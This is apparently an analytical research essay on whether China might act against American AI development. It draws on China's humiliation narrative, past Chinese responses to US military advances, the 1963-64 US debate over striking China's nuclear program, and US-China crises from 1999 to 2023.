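The lesson most often applied to technology is *luohou jiuyao aida*, roughly "the backward get beaten." An online encyclopedia article, *Backwardness brings on beatings by others*, traces the saying to Stalin. In a 1931 speech to industrial managers, *On the Industrialization of Russia*, Stalin refused to slow industrialization, arguing that those who fall behind get beaten. He said the Soviet Union was fifty or a hundred years behind the advanced countries and had ten years to catch up. Germany invaded ten years later, which made the warning look prophetic.

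Mao used the idea in 1963, writing that China would inevitably be beaten if it didn't overcome its economic and technical backwardness within a few decades. Xi repeated the saying in November 2012, two weeks after he became general secretary, at an exhibition on China's history since the Opium War. He has since applied the same reasoning to science. In a May 2016 speech, *Build China into a World Leader in Science and Technology*, he warned that a country slow to innovate could "miss an entire era." In 2018 he named AI first among the information technologies reshaping the world economy, in a speech translated as *Strive to Become the World's Primary Center for Science*. In his 2024 *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference*, he admitted weaknesses in original innovation and talent, and stressed self-sufficiency.

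Xi sounded more confident in 2026. In a speech translated in *Xi's 6-Point Agenda for China's Science & Technology Advancement*, from Tracking People's Daily, he described China as turning from a participant in world science into a leader. China had spent 2.8 percent of its GDP on research and development in 2025, passing the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for the first time. He still said that the rise of AI "both inspires and presses upon us," and he wanted China to become a science and technology power by 2035.

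In these speeches, Xi's remedy for falling behind is to develop faster, and he does not suggest holding back the leading country. But a leader who took the saying literally and thought a rival's lead was permanent would conclude that China was going to be beaten whatever it built, a situation the saying does not address.

### What the public and the leaders believe

The Party uses the story, and experimental evidence suggests that it works. Yiqing Xu and Jiannan Zhao randomly assigned 1,890 Chinese internet users to read one of four texts. One, adapted from a school textbook, described the Boxer Rebellion, an antiforeign uprising around 1900, as a heroic fight against cruel foreign powers. The others were a more balanced account of the rebellion, a story about China's Olympic volleyball team and a passage on interior design. According to SCCEI, readers of the textbook version scored 0.13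 standard deviations higher on an index of national shame, suspicion of foreigners and feelings of superiority. The effect was small, but these readers also became more likely to think that foreign governments wanted to slow China's rise, and to favor retaliation over negotiation in disputes about trade and American sanctions on Huawei.

The effect was larger among people without a college degree (0.2 standard deviations) and absent among graduates. Nearly all of China's leaders have degrees, so this is some evidence against the view that the story drives them. But graduates may have heard the story so often that reading one more page of it made no difference, and the experiment can't distinguish familiarity from disbelief.

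Humiliation may also make compromise harder. In most disputes, there is a range of deals that both sides would prefer to war. Suppose that China and a neighbor would each have an even chance of winning an island in a war, and that each would suffer losses equivalent to 20 percent of the island's value. Both would then prefer any deal that gives China between 30 and 70 percent of the value. If humiliation makes China's losses feel like only 5 percent, China will reject anything below 45 percent. *Humiliation and International Conflict Preferences* (Masterson 2022) found evidence in survey and laboratory experiments that humiliation shrinks this range. *Catching Fire* (Masterson 2024) studied more than 1.6 billion Chinese social media posts and found that when users posted about national humiliation, their followers became more likely to do the same and to post about using military force.

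These studies are of ordinary people, and Masterson applies the findings to governments that already have a humiliation story about a particular dispute. China has such a story about Taiwan but doesn't yet have one about American AI models, though American limits on selling China the chips to build its own models could create one.

The evidence about leaders is less direct. Kaufman quotes Hu Jintao telling the PLA in 2004 that hostile Western forces had not given up "the wild ambition of trying to subjugate us," but leaders have reasons to say such things to soldiers whether or not they believe them. Mao's spending is better evidence. He kept paying for nuclear weapons during a famine, which he would hardly have done if he only wanted a rousing story. But any government facing nuclear threats might have done the same, whatever its history. China's leaders probably believe the core of the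 story, that weakness invites coercion, and use the rest when it suits them.

Even sincere believers can disagree about what to do. Kaufman, writing before Xi took power, found no consensus among Chinese elites. Some thought the international system was still rigged against China and that the country should take a cautious, minimal part in it while building up its strength. Others thought a stronger China could work within the system or change it.

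### Six American advances

The six cases below are the clearest examples of an American advance followed by a Chinese response. An advance that Beijing noticed and ignored would be easy to miss, so these cases can show how China responds when it does, but not how often it responds.

| American advance | How Beijing learned of it | Main response | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bombs, and threats to use them | The bombing of Japan in 1945; American statements in the 1950s | Decision to build a bomb, January 1955; first test, October 1964 | 5 years from the PRC's founding to the decision, 15 to the test |
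| Strategic Defense Initiative, March 1983 | A televised speech | 863 Program, March 1986 | 3 years |
| Precision warfare in Iraq, 1991 | News coverage and PLA studies | New military guidelines, January 1993 | About 2 years |
| Precision bombing of Serbia, 1999 | The campaign itself, which hit China's embassy | "Assassin's mace" weapons; antisatellite test, January 2007 | Months to speed up work, nearly 8 years to the test |
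| Missile defense and prompt strike, from 2001 | Public announcements and tests | First hypersonic glider test, January 2014; many more warheads after 2020 | 12 years to the glider, about 20 to the warheads |
| Third Offset, November 2014; AlphaGo, March 2016 | A public speech; a broadcast match | National AI plan, July 2017 | 32 months from the speech, 16 from the match |

In 1946 Mao called the atomic bomb a paper tiger, but he wanted one once the United States had threatened China with it. President Truman said publicly in November 1950 that Washington was considering using it in Korea. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson 2000) dates Mao's decision to build a bomb to January 1955, during the first crisis over the islands near Taiwan. He knew that China couldn't neutralize the American arsenal but thought that even a few weapons would raise China's standing.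 The 1958 crisis and American nuclear deployments on Taiwan, including the Matador missiles, convinced him that he had been right.

The Soviet Union helped at first and promised a sample bomb, then began to withdraw its aid in June 1959 without delivering one. In *Mao Zedong’s Talk at the Beidaihe Central Committee Work Conference*, Mao (1960) told Party leaders that China had to develop advanced technology anyway. He said it was just as well that Khrushchev had refused, because the debt would have been hard to repay. China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and never attacked the American weapons that had worried Mao.

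In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a partly space-based system to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. China had so few missiles that could reach the United States that even a modest shield might have stopped them. On 3 March 1986 four senior scientists, some of them veterans of China's nuclear and satellite programs, wrote to Deng Xiaoping that other countries were advancing quickly in high technology and China could not wait. Deng called for a quick decision two days later. The resulting program was named 863, after the year and month of the letter. It funded research in seven fields, including lasers, spaceflight and information technology, and part of the money went to "intelligent computers."

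Reagan's missile shield was never built as he described it, so Beijing had responded to a breakthrough that didn't happen. China wasted little money because it had invested in general research that was useful anyway. If China had attacked the American program instead, it would have started a war over a weapon that didn't work.

In the Gulf War of early 1991, an American-led coalition bombed Iraq's army for about six weeks and then defeated it on the ground in about 100 hours. Iraq used many Soviet and Chinese weapons like those of the PLA, so PLA officers could imagine their own army in the place of Iraq's. In January 1993 Jiang Zemin, then China's leader, told the PLA to prepare for local wars under high-technology conditions. China bought much of the technology from Russia, beginning with Su-27 fighters and later adding submarines and destroyers.

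On 7 May 1999, during NATO's war with Serbia over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber hit China's embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington called the bombing an accident, but many Chinese did not believe it. Kaufman cites an article in the Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, which said that this was 1999, not 1899, and that Western powers could no longer plunder China at will. No other episode linked the story of China's humiliation so closely to an American military advance.

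China's leaders responded by speeding up work on what PLA writers call "assassin's mace" weapons, named after a hidden weapon that a weaker fighter uses to defeat a stronger one. China focused on attacking things American forces depended on, such as satellites and aircraft carriers, rather than matching the B-2. In January 2007 it destroyed one of its own old weather satellites with a missile, and it also developed ballistic missiles meant to hit moving ships. Some of this work had begun before 1999, so the bombing probably sped it up more than it changed its direction.

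In December 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the treaty that limited missile defenses. The Pentagon also began work on nonnuclear weapons that could hit targets anywhere in the world within about an hour. Chinese planners worried that the United States might destroy most of China's missiles in a first strike and shoot down the rest. China first tested a hypersonic glider, which can maneuver around defenses, in January 2014. In October 2019 it displayed a glider missile in a parade, before the United States had one in service.

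China also expanded its nuclear arsenal, from the low 200s of warheads in 2020 to more than 600 in 2024 by the Pentagon's estimates. Chinese experts often blame American missile defense, but the long delay between its development and the buildup makes that a weak explanation on its own. Worse relations with Washington, plans for a possible war over Taiwan and Xi's own ambitions may have mattered as much.

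**The Third Offset and AlphaGo.** In November 2014 the Pentagon announced a plan, soon known as the Third Offset, to regain its military edge with technologies such as robotics and AI. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one at Go, an ancient Chinese game. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie in Wuzhen, and Chinese authorities stopped live broadcasts of the match. Two months later the Chinese government published a plan to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.

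AlphaGo probably helped Chinese officials win support for an AI policy they were already developing. The common description of it as China's "Sputnik moment," after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957, gives one match too much credit. Chinese agencies had already issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, and that October the White House published AI reports that Chinese planners could study.

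### Copying, countering and stealing

China responded to each American advance by trying to acquire similar technology, to find a cheaper way to defeat the American version, or to do both. It also stole some of what it needed. In 2010 an American jury convicted Noshir Gowadia, an engineer who had worked on the B-2, of helping China design a stealthy exhaust nozzle for a cruise missile. In 2016 Su Bin, a Chinese businessman, pleaded guilty to conspiring with hackers in China to steal data on American military aircraft, including the F-35 fighter.

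China is not known to have attacked the laboratories, factories or test sites behind any of these advances. Its leaders sometimes used force in the same years for other reasons, and they often threatened to respond to American arms sales or deployments near China. But they responded to American technology itself by trying to catch up with it or get around it.

Both the humiliation story, with its lesson that a backward country should become strong, and ordinary security competition could explain this record. The Soviet Union also built its own bomb and stole American designs, though it had no comparable century of humiliation. These cases therefore don't show that China's responses depended on its history, although that history may have helped leaders persuade people to pay for the programs.

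### Restraint or lack of means

China may have been unable to attack. In 1955 it had no missiles or bombers that could reach the United States. It had a few intercontinental missiles by the 1980s, but using one against an American laboratory would have started a nuclear war that China would have lost. Secret agents might have sabotaged a site or two, but programs such as Reagan's were spread over many laboratories and companies. So in the earlier cases, China would probably have acted the same way whether or not it wanted to strike.

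Six cases without an attack can rule out very little, as a rough calculation shows. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple method for estimating a probability from a few cases, adds one to the number of attacks and two to the number of cases, then divides the first by the second. With no attacks in six cases, the estimated probability of an attack in the next case is one in eight. China had a realistic chance of sabotage only after it learned to break into American networks. If only the two most recent cases count for that reason, the estimate rises to one in four. Neither figure is a serious forecast, because the rule starts by treating every probability as equally likely.

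The best evidence of restraint comes from China's hackers. Su Bin's partners broke into American companies' networks between 2008 and 2014. Hackers with that kind of access can often damage files as well as copy them, but the case against Su concerned only theft. China also had a practical reason to avoid sabotage, which would have exposed the hackers and cut off their supply of designs. That reason would weaken if China stopped believing that copying could close the gap.

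None of the six technological advances forced China to act by a certain time, either, as it had to when American troops approached the Yalu in 1950. China could tolerate American bombers or missile defenses for years while it developed a response. Scenarios in which China attacks an AI project usually assume that it has much less time.

### Washington considers striking China's bomb program

The United States had the means to attack a rival's laboratories, and in 1963 and 1964 it considered attacking China's. Burr and Richelson trace the debate through declassified documents. According to one adviser, President John F. Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s." In January 1963 his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought the United States should be ready to act if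 China would not stop its nuclear program.

In April 1963 the American Joint Chiefs of Staff listed ways to force China to accept a nuclear test ban. The options included sabotage by Nationalist agents, a blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, conventional air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, their acting chairman, called overt force unrealistic in his cover note, though he thought it would work better with Soviet help. In July Kennedy sent Averell Harriman to Moscow to ask whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear program or accept American action against it. Khrushchev was not interested, and he thought a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained."

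In September, Chiang Kai-shek's son, General Chiang Ching-kuo, came to Washington and proposed commando raids. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly as far as the nuclear plant at Baotou without China shooting down their planes. He didn't want to repeat the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 invasion of Cuba. The Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing in December, but it required so many flights that they also proposed studying a nuclear attack.

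Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the case against striking. In 1963 he argued that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power in Asia, because the United States could hit China, which could not hit back at the American mainland. He thought China wanted the bomb mainly to deter an attack. In April 1964 he added that the United States might not know where all the targets were, and that an attack would gain only four or five years, after which China would probably rebuild underground. He also warned that China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia, and that other countries would blame Washington for an unprovoked attack.

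On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's top advisers decided that letting China test its bomb was better than attacking without provocation, and he agreed that day. They did not rule out attacking if war broke out for other reasons, or acting jointly with Moscow. Ten days later Bundy raised the subject with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, who seemed to take a Chinese bomb for granted. Johnson had another reason to wait, because he was campaigning as the candidate of peace.

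A strike might well have failed, because a raid on Baotou alone would have left the more important plant, at Lanzhou, intact. The Lanzhou plant produced its first suitable enriched uranium in January 1964, and China used enriched uranium in the bomb it tested that October. American analysts had expected the bomb to use plutonium and mistook Baotou, which processed uranium, for the site of a plutonium reactor. Robert Johnson thought the Lanzhou plant was unfinished and might never work.

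The American decision not to attack weakens the assumption that a state will attack a rival's breakthrough whenever it can. Kennedy and some of his advisers were alarmed and discussed the idea for more than a year, and the United States had the aircraft to do it. But the targets were uncertain, an attack risked a wider war, and it would probably have gained only a short delay. Chinese leaders thinking about an attack on American AI would face similar problems, but they might give a short delay more weight. The United States in 1964 was far enough ahead of China to tolerate a Chinese bomb test, while a country that feared falling permanently behind might greatly value a delay of four or five years.

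### Beijing and American AI since 2022

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. OpenAI released ChatGPT the following month, so China faced an American lead in AI and an American attempt to preserve it at almost the same time. Its government complained to the World Trade Organization, supported its own chipmakers and, in 2023, barred the American company Micron's products from critical infrastructure. It also used its control of raw materials by requiring licenses to export gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need. In October 2025 it announced much broader controls on rare earths, then suspended them for a year after Xi and President Donald Trump reached a truce.

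Chinese companies meanwhile worked to catch up. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American reasoning models of the time on several tests, and let anyone download it. China's government also proposed a set of international principles for governing AI in 2023, and in November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

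Xi stated Beijing's position most clearly on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *Xi Jinping warns against creating ‘new historical injustices’ in AI era* (Ma, 2026) reports that this was his first in-person appearance at the event since it began in 2018. The phrase "new historical injustices" resembles the language of the century of humiliation, but Xi used it to call for more help for developing countries and a more open approach to AI. According to Xinhua's official report, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), he also praised open-source AI, said that AI must always stay under human control and objected to countries overstretching the idea of national security.

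Other reports emphasized Xi's criticism of Washington. Stanciuc (2026), in *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI*, notes that China had launched its own international AI body the day before the speech. Associated Press' *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026) describes him as chiding the United States for restricting technology sharing. Xi was asking for access to technology and a say in the rules, as one would expect from a government that is behind but thinks it can catch up. He was speaking to an international audience, so the speech is weak evidence of what he would do in a crisis.

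Espionage has continued too. In March 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and datacenters while secretly working with two companies in China. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The larger dispute is now over *distillation*, training one model on the answers of another. In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). If the accusation is true, these companies have been relying on the American systems that an attack would shut down.

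No Chinese attack on an American AI company's datacenters or training runs is publicly known. One could have happened without becoming public, since a company could mistake a small act of sabotage for a software fault or keep quiet about it. Chinese hackers have also gained access to American utilities and could use that access in a war. But four years of public evidence show the same mix of copying, countermeasures and theft as the earlier cases, with more economic pressure because China now controls materials that other countries need.

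China's leaders may not yet think they face a decisive American lead, and Xi's confident speech to scientists in 2026 suggests that they don't. Their threats have mostly concerned American restrictions rather than American progress in AI. On 9 September 2026, the Foreign Ministry answered the US distillation charge by calling for cooperation, while the Commerce Ministry called it groundless and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power. Chen and Li report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) that the Commerce Ministry also promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the charge to suppress Chinese AI companies.

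## Crises between China and the United States, 1999 to 2023

China has usually taken years to respond to a new American weapon, but its leaders have had to respond to military crises within days or hours. They faced at least six serious crises with the United States between 1999 and 2023. There is no public evidence that Beijing ordered its forces to kill Americans in any of them. In October 2020, though, Chinese officials feared an American attack, although the United States had not planned one.

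| Crisis | Trigger | Main Chinese demand | Chinese military moves | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade embassy, May 1999 | American bombs kill three Chinese journalists | Apology, investigation, punishment | None known | Apology, then compensation |
| EP-3, April 2001 | Chinese fighter and American spy plane collide | Apology, end to spy flights | Detention of crew and plane | Letter of regret; crew freed after 11 days |
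| *Impeccable*, March 2009 | Chinese vessels block an American surveillance ship | End to surveillance near China | Close harassment | Talks in Washington within days |
| War scare, October 2020 | Fear of an American attack | End to American "provocations" | Drills, higher readiness | Reassurance; readiness lowered by late January |
| Pelosi visit, August 2022 | House speaker visits Taiwan | Cancellation of the visit | Missile launches and drills around Taiwan | Drills ended after a week; presidents met in November |
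| Balloon, February 2023 | US shoots down a Chinese balloon | Admission of overreaction | None known | Secretary of state visited Beijing in June |

### The Belgrade bombing and the EP-3 collision

Washington blamed the May 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade on faulty maps. China's government condemned the attack within hours as a barbaric violation of its sovereignty. President Bill Clinton tried to telephone Jiang Zemin, who did not take the call until 14 May, a week after the bombing. Jiang and the Politburo Standing Committee decided China's response and suspended talks with the United States on military matters, arms control and human rights.

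Crowds threw stones at the American embassy in Beijing and trapped the ambassador inside. The authorities had provided buses for some of the student protesters. On 9 May Vice President Hu Jintao appeared on television to endorse lawful protest but warned against going too far, and the government ended the demonstrations a few days later. *China's foreign policy crises after the Cold War* (He Kai, 2016) describes the political scientist Jessica Weiss's argument that Beijing allowed the protests to show that nobody could bully China.

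Clinton apologized publicly for the bombing, and by December the United States had agreed to pay $32.5 million in compensation for the victims and the damaged embassy. China agreed to pay $2.87 million for damage to American diplomatic buildings. Kamphausen (2023) writes in *China's Military Decision-making in Times of Crisis and Conflict* that despite the apology and compensation, Beijing still believes the bombing was deliberate.

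On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter intercepted an EP-3, an American electronic surveillance plane, about 110 kilometers from the island of Hainan. The planes collided and the Chinese pilot died. The damaged EP-3 landed without permission at a Chinese air base. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official with any authority. That evening China's Foreign Ministry said the American plane had caused the collision by turning suddenly, which the United States denied. American diplomats first saw the 24 crew members on 3 April.

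Some American scholars blame China's slow replies for the early escalation, while many Chinese blame the US Pacific Command for publicizing the collision before quiet diplomacy had a chance to work. He Kai thinks both acted reasonably, since Beijing wanted time to investigate and the command wanted to protect the crew. Other scholars blame China's slow bureaucracy. The Foreign Ministry and the PLA also differed over how to handle this crisis and the earlier one, according to the Quincy Institute. Jiang depended on the PLA to tell him what had happened in the air, and the PLA had an interest in protecting its pilots.

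Jiang demanded an apology and then left on a planned tour of Latin America. On 11 April the American ambassador delivered a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for the unauthorized landing. The United States did not accept blame for the collision. China released the crew, and in July it returned the plane in pieces. This time the Chinese government stifled protests, which Weiss attributes to its wish to reassure the new George W. Bush administration.

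### The *Impeccable*

On 8 March 2009, about 120 kilometers south of Hainan, five Chinese vessels surrounded the *Impeccable*, an unarmed US Navy ship towing sonar to track submarines. The vessels came within meters of the ship and dropped wood in its path, and the ship's crew sprayed one of them with fire hoses. The Quincy Institute's *Avoiding the Abyss* (2024) counts this near collision among the serious crises of recent decades.

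The Pentagon publicized the incident the next day, and a day later China's Foreign Ministry accused the *Impeccable* of breaking Chinese and international law. It is unclear whether anyone in Beijing had ordered the harassment, but the vessels came from several agencies, which suggests some planning. Washington sent a destroyer to escort the ship. China's foreign minister was already on his way to Washington, where he and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton agreed that the two countries should avoid such incidents. Neither government changed its position on whether the ship had a right to be there.

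### The war scare of October 2020

Relations were already bad by the summer of 2020. In July Washington hardened its position on the South China Sea and closed China's consulate in Houston, and Beijing closed the American consulate in Chengdu in return. In August the American health secretary visited Taiwan. A Chinese think tank cited in the South China Morning Post's *China feared US was trying to provoke a reaction* counted at least 17 American bomber missions near China's southern coast that year, about a third more than in earlier years. President Trump was behind in the polls before the November election, and in early October he caught Covid-19 and vowed to punish China.

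Many people in China came to believe these events were part of a plan. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, later gave Congress a timeline of the scare in a memorandum, *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders*. In August, several Chinese scholars said they feared the Trump administration would provoke a conflict to win the election. By mid-September, PLA officials were saying that China's leaders were worried about such a plot. Later that month, state media speculated about an "October surprise," the American term for a late event that swings an election. By mid-October, the PLA was accusing the United States of preparing to attack Chinese interests in the South China Sea.

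China's spies seem to have made the problem worse. According to Axios' *Mark Milley's crisis*, Pentagon officials learned in mid-October that Chinese intelligence had raised the possibility of a surprise American strike. One American source blamed bad informants and "wag the dog" thinking, a reference to a film in which a president's aides invent a war to distract voters.

Statistical studies give little support to the theory that leaders start wars as a distraction, as He Kai notes, and China's own record mostly contradicts it. But the suspicion had some basis in 2020. Defense Secretary Mark Esper feared that someone in the White House would order an unusual military action to improve Trump's ratings, though he was thinking of Iran, according to Talking Points Memo's *Esper Warned Armed Forces Against Being Coopted By Trump*, an article on his memoir.

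Chinese analysts therefore had a plausible motive, real American actions that seemed to fit the theory, and informants who apparently confirmed it. Once they held the theory, harmless events could look like further evidence. For example, the Pentagon had moved a deployment to Asia forward by a couple of weeks to allow for Covid quarantine. Esper realized how Beijing would see more planes arriving just before the election, and he postponed the exercise.

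He also had officials tell the PLA that the United States did not intend to attack. On 21 October foreign media claimed that all five of the PLA's regional commands were on high alert, and the next day Esper told Milley to call his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. They spoke eight days later, on 30 October. The two militaries have a secure link, but Milley wrote that his staff had to request each call through the American embassy in Beijing, and that arranging one took "days if not weeks."

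The first call did not end the scare. On 9 November Trump fired Esper, whom the PLA considered reliable, and later that month an American admiral made an unannounced visit to Taiwan. A Chinese military source told the South China Morning Post that Beijing now suspected Washington of trying to goad the PLA into retaliating. On 31 December the PLA asked for another call, and Milley and Li spoke on 8 January 2021. The two militaries had confirmed the date on 4 January, two days before the attack on the US Capitol, although accounts of the call often link it to the attack. According to American reports, the PLA was lowering its readiness by 30 January. Trump had left office ten days earlier, so it is hard to tell how much the calls helped.

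Several of Trump's officials deny that there was a war scare. John Ratcliffe, then director of national intelligence, said that "there was nothing to de-escalate," according to The Washington Times (2021). Former secretary of state Mike Pompeo and former national security adviser Robert O'Brien also said, through associates, that they had seen no intelligence of a war scare. The newspaper suggests that Milley mistook Chinese propaganda for fear. This is a reasonable suspicion, because much of Milley's public timeline consists of things Beijing wanted Americans to hear, and Beijing's complaints helped get an exercise postponed.

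But the PLA also gave orders that would have had little value as propaganda. After Esper spoke to China's defense minister in August, Beijing told troops in the South China Sea not to fire the first shot, according to one of the Post's sources. Responsible Statecraft (2021) repeats another unnamed source's claim that an order to avoid inflammatory remarks came from the "top." The RAND paper *Understanding China's National Security Decisionmaking* (Burdette, Mei and colleagues, 2026) treats the fear as real but says it was unfounded. The underlying intelligence is still secret, but at least some senior people in Beijing were probably worried.

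Milley feared that China might strike first, according to Michigan Public (2021), and PLA doctrine gave him some reason to. But the PLA reportedly held drills, raised its readiness, complained through several channels and told its troops not to shoot first. This is the best recent evidence of how Beijing behaves when it suspects an American attack is coming, and the response was more cautious than the PLA's textbooks would suggest. Nobody outside China knows how likely its leaders thought the attack was, though, and they might have behaved differently if they had been certain.

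### The Pelosi visit and the balloon

In July 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, was planning to visit Taiwan, and President Joe Biden had no power to stop her. On 28 July Xi warned Biden by telephone that those who play with fire would perish by it. Pelosi landed on 2 August. China announced live-fire drills that night and began them on 4 August, after she had left. It fired about ten ballistic missiles into the sea around Taiwan and sent large numbers of ships and aircraft across the median line of the Taiwan Strait. Xi almost certainly approved the response, since he had delivered the warning himself.

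Beijing also suspended several channels for military talks. According to press reports at the time, Chinese commanders did not return calls from the Pentagon. Washington kept an aircraft carrier in the region but postponed a routine test of a nuclear-capable missile to avoid raising tensions. The PLA ended the drills on 10 August, and Xi and Biden met in Indonesia in November, but Chinese aircraft have routinely crossed the median line ever since.

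The balloon crisis began with a mistake by China, or at least an embarrassment for it. A large Chinese balloon entered American airspace over Alaska on 28 January 2023 and drifted across the country. After the Pentagon made this public, China's Foreign Ministry said on 3 February that it was a weather balloon blown off course and expressed regret, which it rarely does. Secretary of State Antony Blinken called off a trip to Beijing, and on 4 February an American fighter shot the balloon down off South Carolina. China then called the American response an overreaction.

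Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart soon after the balloon was shot down. China's Defense Ministry refused, saying later that Washington had not created the right atmosphere. Two weeks after the shootdown, China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, told Blinken that the United States must repair the damage it had done to relations. Biden later said that Xi had not known where the balloon was. If so, Xi had to manage a crisis that his subordinates had started. Blinken finally went to Beijing in June, and military talks resumed after Xi and Biden met in California in November.

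### Unanswered calls and managed anger

Chinese officials were slow to talk in most of these crises, but for different reasons. In 2001 they probably did not know what to say, because the PLA, the Foreign Ministry and the top leaders first had to agree on a version of events. The Quincy Institute adds that Chinese intelligence reaches leaders through separate channels and that junior officials tend to hold back bad news. In 1999, 2022 and 2023 Beijing chose not to take the calls, apparently to show anger. It was much more willing to talk during the war scare. The PLA refused to attend routine talks on safety at sea on 14 December 2020, but two weeks later it asked to speak to Milley. These few cases suggest that Beijing seeks contact when it is frightened and that its refusals to talk can be a way of showing anger. If so, an unanswered call would be weak evidence that China was preparing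 to attack.

China has also resisted American efforts to make communication more reliable, turning down Blinken's proposal for a direct military crisis line in June 2023. According to Kamphausen, Beijing thinks such "guardrails" would legitimize the American patrols and flights near its coast that it wants to stop. If American crews feel less safe, Washington might send fewer of them. The PLA may also see less need for a hotline because of its faith in war control. Its strategists discount the chance of accidental escalation, according to the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (2021).

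Beijing's demands for an apology left some room for compromise. In 2001 it accepted a letter that Chinese officials could call an apology and American officials could call an expression of sympathy. It also managed public anger to suit its diplomacy, encouraging protests in 1999 and preventing them in 2001. This is some evidence against the fear that Chinese nationalism would force leaders into a fight they did not want, although both cases predate social media.

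China refrained from deliberate killing but still behaved dangerously. The Chinese fighter pilot who died in 2001 had flown too close to the EP-3. In June 2023, while Washington was trying to restore contact, a Chinese destroyer nearly collided with an American one in the Taiwan Strait.

### He Kai's account of when leaders escalate

He Kai drew on prospect theory to explain why Chinese leaders escalate some crises and back down in others. According to this psychological theory, people tend to take more risk to avoid a loss than to make a gain. For example, most people would rather have $500 for certain than flip a coin for $1,000 or nothing, but they would rather flip a coin to lose $1,000 or nothing than lose $500 for certain.

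In He Kai's model, leaders fear losing power. Whether they feel secure depends on the severity of the crisis, their authority at home, and the pressure they face from abroad. He Kai expects leaders who feel secure to avoid risk and accommodate the other side, either fully or conditionally, and leaders who feel that they are losing to gamble on diplomatic or military coercion. He Kai classes China's response to the Belgrade bombing as diplomatic coercion and its response to the EP-3 collision as conditional accommodation. Comparing the two crises is a useful test of the model because Jiang led China in both, and both involved Chinese deaths and a violation of Chinese sovereignty.

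The model fits 1999 well. NATO had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade while fighting a war without United Nations approval. Jiang was also under strain at home. Two weeks earlier, about 10,000 followers of the Falun Gong spiritual movement had surrounded the leaders' compound in Beijing, and the tenth anniversary of the Tiananmen crackdown was less than a month away.

He Kai's model fits the 2001 collision less well. The collision was less severe than the 1999 bombing, and Jiang was more secure, with China close to joining the World Trade Organization. But foreign pressure was arguably high, since Bush had called China a strategic competitor and was about to approve a large arms sale to Taiwan. The model predicts accommodation only if the lower severity and Jiang's stronger position outweighed that pressure. A simpler explanation is that China held 24 Americans in 2001 and could trade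 them for a letter, whereas in 1999 it had nothing to trade. He Kai accepts that several explanations can fit the same decision and offers his own as an alternative, without claiming to disprove the others.

The difference he explains is also fairly small. Diplomatic coercion in 1999 meant suspending talks, which carried little risk of war, while accommodation in 2001 still included holding an American crew for 11 days. He cites only one of his eight cases, the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, as military coercion. The model may therefore predict how harsh China's diplomacy will be better than it predicts whether China will use force.

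### Low stakes and a way out

The Belgrade bombing and the EP-3 collision were so mild by historical standards that the International Crisis Behavior project, a leading dataset, does not count either as an international crisis. In all six confrontations, both governments wanted a way out and could find one without giving up anything they considered vital. Washington could write a letter, pay compensation or postpone an exercise without losing much. China's restraint in such cases is weak evidence of what it would do if backing down meant a serious and lasting loss.

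The reassurance of 2020 was also unusually easy to give, because the United States had no plan to attack. Even so, the PLA relaxed only after two rounds of calls and perhaps a change of president. If Beijing had feared something Washington was actually doing, Milley could not have truthfully told Li there was nothing to worry about.

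## Whether China takes more risks under Xi Jinping

Unlike Mao and Deng, Xi has not started a war since he took power in November 2012. But in that time China has built military bases on disputed reefs, its soldiers have killed Indian soldiers in the Himalayas, and the PLA has practiced blockading Taiwan.

Analysts draw two conclusions from this. Some think Xi broke with the caution of Deng and his successors. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, wrote in *CCP Decision Making and Xi Jinping’s Centralization of Authority* (2022) that Chinese diplomacy now reflects Xi's taste for confrontation and that decisions on using the military depend more on his personal discretion. Others think China has changed its methods and uses them more often, but avoids war as carefully as before.

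### Conduct since 2012

In November 2013 China declared an air defense identification zone, an area where it wanted foreign aircraft to identify themselves, over much of the East China Sea. The zone covered the Senkaku Islands and overlapped the zones of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Within days, two American bombers flew through it without notifying China, which only monitored them.

In 2014 China began piling sand onto reefs it held in the South China Sea. By 2015 it had created more than 3,000 acres of land, which it then fortified. Vietnam had done the same on a much smaller scale. The United States responded by sailing warships close to the new islands, but China kept them.

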